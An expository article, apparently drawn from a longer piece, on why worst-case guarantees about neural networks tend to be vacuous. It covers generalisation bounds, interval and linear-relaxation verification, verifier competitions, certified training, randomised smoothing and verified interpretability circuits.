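# Why worst-case guarantees about neural networks become vacuous, and what rigorous interpretability can do instead

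## What a guarantee about a network says and when it says nothing

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. Each layer is made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −3 and no bias, a ReLU neuron outputs 1 for the inputs 2 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a fully specified mathematical function.

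The last layer of a network that picks one of several answers computes a number for each answer, called a logit, and the network picks the answer with the largest logit. Its accuracy is the share of inputs on which it picks the right answer. Accuracy is only defined for a given input distribution, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each occurs. A digit reader can be 99% accurate on scanned envelopes and poor on photographs of street signs.

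Nobody chooses a network's weights by hand, so a person can have the complete list of them and still not know why the network's answers are right. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the weights into an algorithm that a human can follow. Researchers in the field mostly gather evidence by experiment, switching off part of a network to see what changes, but a guarantee requires a proof.

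### The form of a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a guarantee as a lower bound on an average score:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer for that input, and f is a rule that scores the output. E averages the score over inputs from a stated distribution, and b is the bound that the proof establishes. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy. Other scoring rules fit the same template if a person can write them down exactly. This is easy for a rule that checks whether the network names the largest of four numbers, but much harder for one that checks whether it does no harm.

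A bound is sound if the inequality holds for the network in question. It is tight if b is close to the true average, and the distance between the two is the slack. If a network is 99.9% accurate, a proven bound of at least 95% is sound and has a slack of 4.9 percentage points. A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules out nothing that anyone considered possible. The extreme case is "the accuracy is at least 0%", which holds for every network, trained or not. In practice, whether a bound counts as vacuous depends on what people expected beforehand. Many researchers call a bound for a language model vacuous if blind guessing would satisfy it.

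In the scheme of Gross and colleagues, a proof consists of a computation that takes the weights and returns a number, and a general argument that this number never exceeds the true average, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and the computation can be long, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the computation. The trivial proof ignores the weights and returns 0, which takes no computation. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, so its bound equals the true average. Their transformer proofs deal with sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, for which brute force takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A computer can do that many, but a fifth number would take the count past a billion. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, which is too many for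 any computer to run through.

A useful guarantee for a larger network therefore needs a compact proof, one that takes far less computation than brute force and still keeps b well above zero. Such a proof saves computation by treating many inputs at once or by replacing a complicated part of the network with a simpler one. Each shortcut leaves some details unexamined, and a sound proof has to assume the worst about them. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, identifies this worst-case assumption as the basic problem. A proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and each interaction adds an error term that loosens the bound.

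### What the worst case ranges over

"Worst case" can mean at least three things in this literature, and a bound that assumes the worst case in one sense may rest on much milder assumptions in another.

A worst-case guarantee can state that some property holds for every input in a set, for instance that changing a pixel of a particular photograph by less than a given amount never changes the photograph's label. Interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each neuron can reach, give guarantees of this kind. The averaged guarantee above does not, at least on its face, because a network with 99.9% accuracy can still give a disastrous answer on a single input.

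The worst case can also be taken over the unexplained parts of one network. If an interpretation describes a weight matrix as a simple pattern plus a small remainder, the proof keeps the pattern and replaces the remainder with whatever values would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Their transformer proofs depend on it, as do compact proofs about networks for modular arithmetic. These proofs also take a worst case over inputs, but only within groups. If the network might get the worst input in a group wrong, the proof may count the whole group as wrong. A mechanistic estimate replaces the remainder with a best guess instead of the worst values, so it doesn't provide a guarantee.

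Finally, the worst case can range over all the networks that fit a description, such as "this architecture, with no errors on the training data". Classical generalisation bounds work like this. They hardly use the particular weights that training found, and they must hold for the worst network that fits the description. Gross and colleagues also use a general argument that holds "for any model", but they compute the bound from the weights of the actual network, and the result applies only to that network.

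### What sampling gives instead

The obvious alternative to a proof is to draw inputs at random, run the network on them and average the results. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on how many inputs are possible. If a network is right 90% of the time, ten thousand runs estimate its accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the error. A proof is rarely a better way to find an average than sampling, provided the samples can be drawn from the right distribution.

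Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose the network completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/10,000. So, at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. Statisticians call the general form of this bound, 3/n after n clean trials, the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review medical trials, recommends the rule for this situation and warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment never causes the effect. Lowering the bound to 3 in a billion takes a billion clean runs.

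Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through this arithmetic for safety tests of language models. A perfect record on AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, leaves room for a harm rate of about 0.57%. Such tests can still be useful if the worry is a harm rate of 1%, because 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing the model under 5%. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, since a perfect record on the 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and dangerous ones once it handles billions of requests.

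All of this assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Kaur lists this as a separate condition, and testing more prompts does not satisfy it. Ten thousand runs without a failure on English questions provide no statistical information about questions in Finnish, or about inputs an attacker has designed to cause a failure.

A proof about average accuracy does not automatically rule out rare failures. Suppose a network fails on exactly one of the 16.8 million sequences. Ten thousand random runs have a 0.06% chance of hitting that sequence, while the brute-force proof is certain to find it. A compact proof that the accuracy is at least 95% does not rule out the failure, because it allows the network to fail on up to 5% of the sequences, or some 840,000. To exclude the single failure, the bound would have to exceed 99.99999%. Worst-case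 reasoning is therefore worth the effort against rare failures only when the bound has almost no slack, or when the proof covers every input in a set rather than their average.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound applies to a training procedure. It limits how much worse the resulting network can do on new examples than on its training examples, when both are drawn from the same unknown distribution. The proofs of Gross and colleagues, by contrast, cover one finished network and a known input distribution. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) defines a generalisation bound as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the true error is at most the training error plus a penalty. The penalty falls as the number of training examples grows, and in most versions it rises with some measure of the complexity of the network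 or the family it comes from.

The classical penalties were too large to give useful bounds for neural networks. The best known of them, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family of networks can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, so the bound on the error stays above 100% until the training examples outnumber the weights. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017), 72 neurons in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous on MNIST, the standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training. (Each neuron has 784 weights, one per pixel, so the layer has 56,448.) Dziugaite and Roy also point to experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in which networks reached almost zero training error even on random labels. The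 family therefore contains networks that have memorised their examples and learned nothing. More careful algebra would not have solved the problem, because a bound that covers every network with a low training error has to cover those networks too.

Their own bound uses a framework called PAC-Bayes (the first half stands for "probably approximately correct"). One fixes a probability distribution P over weights in advance. After training one chooses a second distribution Q, a cloud of weight settings around the trained ones that do about equally well. With m training examples, a simplified form of the result is

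error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud has moved away from P and how much it has narrowed. If many settings near the trained one work, the cloud can be wide and the penalty small. On a two-class version of MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy got bounds of 16–22% on the test error. This was a breakthrough for theory and a poor estimate of the error, since ordinary held-out data gave a bound of about 3%. It also applied to a stochastic network, one that draws its weights afresh from Q on every run, and not to the network that training had produced.

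Image classifiers now have much tighter bounds. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound within 8.0 percentage points of the test error for an unmodified network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The method retrains the network on part of the data and classifies the held-out rest by its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. It then adds up how often that classifier errs, how often the retrained network disagrees with it, and how often the retrained network disagrees with the original network. The bound does not include a count of weights. Every term is a failure rate on held-out inputs with a confidence margin, so the bound is tight because the method is very close to sampling. Bazinet and colleagues, who tested their method on networks up to GPT-2, likewise measure disagreement with a simpler surrogate on extra data. They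 judge that most other bounds remain vacuous for medium-to-large networks or hold only for a modified version of the model.

For language models, the main tool has been compression. A network that fits into few bits is one of relatively few possibilities, which leaves less room for memorising. The first bounds of this type treated whole documents as the examples and needed compression by a factor of more than 100, which ruined the model. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead, and reached non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the calculation. Language-model loss is the average surprise at the next token, measured here in nats (one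 nat is about 1.44 bits). Blind guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats. A typical model has a training loss near 2, and the bound adds a penalty of about 1.8. In terms of equally likely tokens, the training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 and the bound to choosing among about 45. A bound equivalent to 50,000 would be vacuous. The guarantee is therefore informative, but narrow. It applies when each next token is redrawn while the text before it stays as it was in the training data, and it covers a compressed and smoothed copy of the model.

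A bound can also be non-vacuous but only slightly better than blind guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting the internal features that a model uses. Its bound on the loss of GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for blind guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and is vacuous.

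The strongest bounds so far are for fine-tuning, where the penalty applies only to the change from a given base model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, programming and database queries. They then transferred what the model had learned into an update that was on average 14,796 times more compressible, which lost 3–16% of the accuracy. The resulting lower bounds on accuracy are 6–11% below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The bounds hold only if the model is used on questions from the same distribution as the training questions. According to Zhu and colleagues, nobody has shown that such compression is possible without losing accuracy in the much larger models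 that companies deploy.

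## Interval bounds, from two neurons to small image classifiers

Interval bound propagation is the way to prove something about a network for a whole set of inputs that takes the least computation. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose that every pixel in an image of a digit may get lighter or darker by up to ε. Each pixel then has a lowest and a highest value. These give limits for every neuron in the first layer, which give limits for the second layer, and so on up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for "seven" is still above the highest possible logit for every other digit, no permitted change can make the network classify the image as anything else.

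### One layer at a time

It is convenient to describe a range by its centre and its radius, so [1, 3] has centre 2 and radius 1. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule as

new centre = W · (old centre) + b

new radius = |W| · (old radius)

where |W| is W with all its minus signs dropped. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radii can only add up, since in the worst case every term of the sum reaches its extreme at once. ReLU never puts two numbers in the wrong order, so one can apply it to the two ends of the range separately, and [−3, 2] becomes [0, 2]. The whole computation costs about as much as two runs of the network.

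A neuron with weights 2 and −3, no bias, and inputs between 0 and 1 has centre −0.5 and radius 2.5 before the ReLU, so its range is [−3, 2]. The inputs (0, 1) give −3 and the inputs (1, 0) give 2, so the neuron reaches both ends. The method is exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently.

Slack appears as soon as two neurons depend on the same input. Let x lie between 1 and 3, let two neurons both output x, and let the next layer subtract one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval rule gives centre 2 − 2 = 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so the range is [−2, 2]. This happens because the next layer receives only the two ranges, with no record that the two numbers are equal. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, split a network into elementary steps and write down the interval rule for each. Copying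 a value is the only step that adds slack, because the possible pairs (x, x) lie on a diagonal line and the rule replaces that line with the full square around it.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the quantity to bound as the difference between the right logit and each of the others, so one can avoid the loss in the last layer by subtracting the weights before applying the interval rule. This shortcut isn't available in earlier layers, where the loss compounds. An example is a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 in which each layer rotates the point by 45 degrees. The weights are all 1/√2 or −1/√2, so each layer multiplies the interval's radius by √2, and after 20 layers the computed range is [−1,024, 1,024]. But rotation preserves distance from the origin, and no point in the starting square is farther than √2 from it, so the true values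 stay between −1.42 and 1.42 at any depth. After eight layers, the rotations add up to 360 degrees and the network returns its input exactly, yet the interval bound is 16 times too wide. Replacing each number z with the pair ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose difference is z, gives a ReLU network with the same bounds.

Interval bounds are worse for random weights than for rotations. ReLU networks are commonly initialized by drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer, because this keeps typical activations about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is then 2/√(πn). If the network has no biases and its n inputs lie between −1 and 1, the radius at a first-layer neuron is the sum of n absolute weights, about 2√(n/π), or 18 at width 256. The ReLU turns the range into [0, 18]. Later layers receive no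 negative inputs, so only the positive weights, about half of them, can raise the upper bound. It grows by a factor of about √(n/π) per layer, roughly 9 at width 256, and reaches about 7 billion in the tenth layer.

Starting with small ranges only delays this growth. Around a particular input, about half the neurons output zero, so the radius again grows by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. If each input can change by up to 1/255, the radius is 0.07 in the first layer, 0.6 in the second and 5.8 in the third, where the activations are typically around 1.

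The true maximum can be far above what a typical input produces, so not all of the 7 billion is slack. In the first layer, the bound of 18 has no slack, because the neuron outputs exactly 18 when each input is 1 where its weight is positive and −1 where it is negative. A random input gives a value of about 1 in size. A rough calculation shows how much slack there is by the tenth layer. The vector of 256 inputs has Euclidean length at most 16, a random layer of this kind stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2√2, and ReLU never lengthens one. This caps every tenth-layer neuron at about 260,000, so a factor of at least 27,000 in the interval bound is slack.

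### Straight lines instead of ranges

The obvious fix is to carry formulas forward instead of intervals. The two identical neurons both have the formula x, so their difference is 0. The rotation network is linear, so formulas give its exact range at any depth. Formulas also stay exact through a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative, since it returns either its input or zero. The difficulty is the unstable ReLU, whose input range includes both signs.

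Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, unify a large family of methods that fence in such a ReLU with straight lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. The fast methods keep only one line above the graph and one below it, whose slope is between 0 and 1. They can then substitute backwards, layer by layer, until a single linear formula in the original inputs bounds the output. The verifier α-CROWN tunes the lower slopes by gradient ascent.

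Let x now lie between −1 and 1, and let the two identical neurons both output ReLU(x). The true difference between their outputs is still 0. Intervals bound it by 1, while the upper line (x + 1)/2 and the lower line x/2 bound it by 1/2. No other lines would give a smaller bound, because at x = 0 the triangle allows one neuron to output 1/2 and the other to output 0.

Salman and colleagues call the general version of this leftover the convex relaxation barrier. A method that relaxes each neuron separately can do no better than the optimum over all the triangles together, and they proved that several seemingly different methods share this limit. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the optimum for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in order to bound the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. A relaxation proves a lower bound on this size, and an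 attack, which follows the gradient in search of a bad input, gives an upper bound. The optimal relaxation did only slightly better than an existing fast method. The attack's upper bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the optimal relaxation's lower bound.

The barrier applies to one family of methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation of the single neuron, and a fast algorithm built on it beats the best bound that the triangles allow. The leading verifiers mostly get past the barrier by splitting cases. If the inputs in the example are split at x = 0, both neurons output 0 on the left and x on the right, so the difference is always 0. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. It picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, bounds each with straight lines, and splits again only where the bound is still too weak.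 The answer is exact if the method runs to the end, but 50 unstable neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

### Why exact answers are hard

We have reason to doubt that any algorithm avoids such an explosion on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced an exact verifier for ReLU networks, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would prove P = NP.

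Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Its second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Requiring this sum to be zero excludes inputs between 0 and 1. The 3-SAT problem therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. The verifier competition described below has a test set of this kind, with up to 100 variables, because its designer knows the right answers in advance.

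NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, so trained networks could be much easier to verify. The difficulty depends heavily on how they were trained. Salman and colleagues report that exact verification is fast for networks trained with relaxed bounds and much slower for normally trained ones. Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for one input to a network with 300 neurons.

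### What verifiers can settle now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each specifies a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

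SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then tries straight-line bounds without case splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and the designers of several test sets had removed the questions that simple bounds could answer.

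The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, a 2010s image classifier, with 18 questions, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The number of weights doesn't predict difficulty well. Some networks with tens of millions of weights had only two or five inputs, while the vision transformers had about 70,000 weights, two or three layers and an accuracy of around 60% on CIFAR-10. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies pairs of computed quantities and passes the results through a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1.

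A verifier's reported proof can also be wrong, partly because a verifier is a large program that may have bugs. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and the winner gave one. Many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved based on a search that its author describes as unsound. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to output a proof of each property they report as proved.

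### Networks trained for the verifier

Certified training changes the network itself, whereas straight lines and case splits only improve the proof. For each training example, the program computes interval bounds, takes the worst logits they allow, and adjusts the weights so that the correct class still has the highest logit. Weights whose effects would cancel for every real input still widen the intervals, so training discourages networks that depend on such cancellations.

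This works well enough to make intervals useful again. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes interval propagation as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that, oddly, the least accurate bounds have given the best results in training, although they fail to certify ordinarily trained networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a network trained with intervals on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 54.2% under the interval bound and 56.0% under a complete verifier, so the looseness of the interval bound explained few of its failures to certify an image. However, training this way reduced ordinary accuracy to 67.5%, while good ordinary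 classifiers exceed 95%.

MNIST is much easier. In the 2018 experiments that made interval training popular, Gowal and colleagues certified about 92% of test digits against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while ordinary accuracy stayed around 98%.

Newer methods mix the interval loss with the loss on attacked examples, which recovers some accuracy but makes the resulting networks harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the share of images that the network labels correctly but for which some permitted change alters the label. It can be calculated by subtraction because a complete verifier ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

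| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Correct, but with a real counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | at least 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | at least 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | at least 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | at least 21.8% |
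| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | at least 11.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | at least 9.5% |

At 8/255, even a perfect verifier would barely narrow the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy, because nearly all of it comes from real weakness in the networks. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one but may be more robust. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The time limit is too short to determine which network is more robust. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues gave 60.5% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so progress at 2/255 has been slow.

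Mirman and colleagues suspected that interval analysis itself caused part of the gap, and proved two theorems that support this. Both concern points on a line with alternating labels, two units apart. For just three such points, no ReLU network of any shape allows interval analysis to certify every range around each point, right up to the boundary with its neighbour, even though a network with one hidden layer can classify all those ranges correctly. The second theorem allows gaps between the ranges. If each range has radius α, interval analysis cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which means nine or more when α = 1/2.

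It is debatable how far this explains the practical gap. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier analogue, for networks that intervals can analyse, of the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, and it needs only two hidden layers. The three-point theorem also depends on demanding certificates right up to the boundary, whereas practical tests use a fixed radius. It does show that a network can be perfectly robust and still be impossible to certify with intervals, however long one trains.

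Certified training thus obtains a non-vacuous bound by replacing the network. This works for an engineer who can choose which network to install, but it does not help someone who wants to know about an existing network, because the retrained network's certificate does not apply to the original.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives up proof in the strict sense and in return needs no access to the weights. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent label. In the best-known version, by Cohen and colleagues, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the network gives the winning label on a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, then the majority answer stays the same for every image within distance

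σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 the radius is 2.33σ.

The argument takes the worst case over every function that gives the winning label with frequency p. Moving the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label loses the most if it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight toward that boundary. Even then, its share falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is below the radius.

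We don't know p exactly, so we estimate a lower bound by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Even if a million copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 4.35σ. More noise gives a larger radius but also degrades the image and reduces accuracy. The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, so the original network may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image. Salman and colleagues leave smoothing out of their framework because it certifies only with high probability.

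### The neighbourhood of a test image

Nearly all of these certificates concern small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. A certified accuracy of 66% means that, for 66% of 10,000 test images, the verifier proved that the network correctly classifies every image in the neighbourhood. This percentage is a valid estimate for new images only if they come from the same distribution. To get a proof for a particular new image, one has to run the verifier again.

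The neighbourhoods are also tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a cube that allows each of them to change by 2/255 fills at most about 1 part in 10⁵⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. Volume overstates the problem, because most of that space is noise that no camera would record, but a rotated aeroplane or an aeroplane in fog also lies far outside every cube. Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy. A network that outputs "cat" for every image is perfectly robust, so a certificate is useful only because a person has labelled the image at the centre.

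A proof about behaviour on all inputs requires a formula for the right answer on all inputs. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, but some control problems have one. Ladner and colleagues describe cersyve, a set of tests in which the verifier must show that a safety condition holds in every state a system can be in. The set has only 12 questions, and its systems have two to six state variables. ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and the test case for Reluplex, uses networks with five inputs and likewise comes with properties that cover whole ranges of flight situations.

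Language models are at the other extreme. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every token sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. One could instead limit how fast a model's output can change anywhere, but according to the same paper, this reduces accuracy and yields certificates too weak to justify the loss. A verifier that reads the weights isn't subject to this worst-case lower bound on the number of runs, but it has to deal with slack in its bounds.

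### Verifiers applied to circuits

Some researchers have begun to apply verifiers to interpretations. In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting every other part to zero or to its average value and checking whether the outputs stay about the same on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a neighbourhood of inputs. It joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and uses α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than a tolerance δ in that neighbourhood. Its algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if α,β-CROWN can still prove the bound.

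On CIFAR-10 the verified circuits had on average 19 filters (the small pattern detectors that make up image networks), and each took about 50 minutes to find. The same search with sampled inputs took a quarter of a second and gave circuits of 16 filters, but only 46.5% of those stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. On three other data sets the share was 9.5% to 27.6%. All the verified circuits stay within the tolerance by construction, so the informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how few extra filters are needed to prevent it.

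Hadad and colleagues also let the switched-off parts take any values they could have for some input in a neighbourhood. This is a milder version of pessimal ablation, which picks the most harmful values. Circuits found by setting the rest to zero passed this test 38% to 58% of the time. The stricter requirement can also improve the search for small circuits. Adding a part to an ordinary circuit can make it worse, so a search that removes one part at a time may stop at three parts when one of them would be enough. Under certain conditions, a circuit that tolerates every reachable value of the rest also still works when parts are added, so the search ends with a circuit that would fail if any group of its parts were removed.

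Interval bounds also lose correlations in transformers. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, that both depend on the same input. Interval bounds treat them as unrelated, just as they would give x · x the range [−1, 1] for x between −1 and 1, when the true range is [0, 1]. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the products as polynomials in the input and also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is certainly the largest. The ranges alone would allow the first and second to tie at 0.5.

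They mainly tested whether an attention head keeps its highest attention weight on the same token when the input changes slightly. In the second layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they certified this in 92.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% for a straight-line method and 3.8% for intervals. Attacks failed in 95% of cases, so at most about 2.5% more could have been certified. In the second layer of GPT-2, they certified 47.9% of cases, and attacks failed in 78.1%. For the next larger GPT-2, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9%.

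The method also separated two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had put in one class. Both attend to an earlier copy of the current word. On 60 test sentences, one kept its target under a small perturbation every time and the other in 1.7% of cases. At four times that perturbation, neither had a certificate. Zhang and colleagues put perturbations of about this larger size at only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified neighbourhoods do not contain a single changed word. Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not proof.

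Proving bounds is much harder when the neighbourhood includes changed words. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model because the stand-ins' features are easier to read. They consider all the inputs made by replacing words with synonyms, and everything in between, and bound the largest difference between the stand-in and the original in each layer of GPT-2. Both the proved bound and the difference that attacks find rise in later layers, so looseness in the bound doesn't explain all of the growth. Retraining the stand-in with the verifier's bound as part of the loss cut the bound by about 90% in the layer they studied most closely, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model itself, which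 changes its predicted next word for 21% of single-synonym replacements.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomised smoothing for a different purpose, to give a guarantee about the search for a circuit. It repeats the search on random subsets of the examples, keeps the parts on which the runs agree, and certifies that a limited number of edits to the examples would leave the circuit unchanged. The circuit could be stable in this sense and still describe the network badly.

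None of these methods yet certifies an interpretation of a whole language model. Ranges carried through the full model become too wide to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff start each layer with a new set of activations obtained by running examples. They propose to join the layers by proving that every output of one layer falls within the set assumed for the next. In their experiments, the assumed sets are still too small for this proof, by a factor of five in the sixth layer of GPT-2.

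## Proofs about a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues first worked out how a small transformer does its task. They then used that knowledge, which verifiers don't use, to prove a lower bound on the transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs. They chose a very easy task to find out whether it is possible at all to reason formally about a network with less computation than running it on every input.

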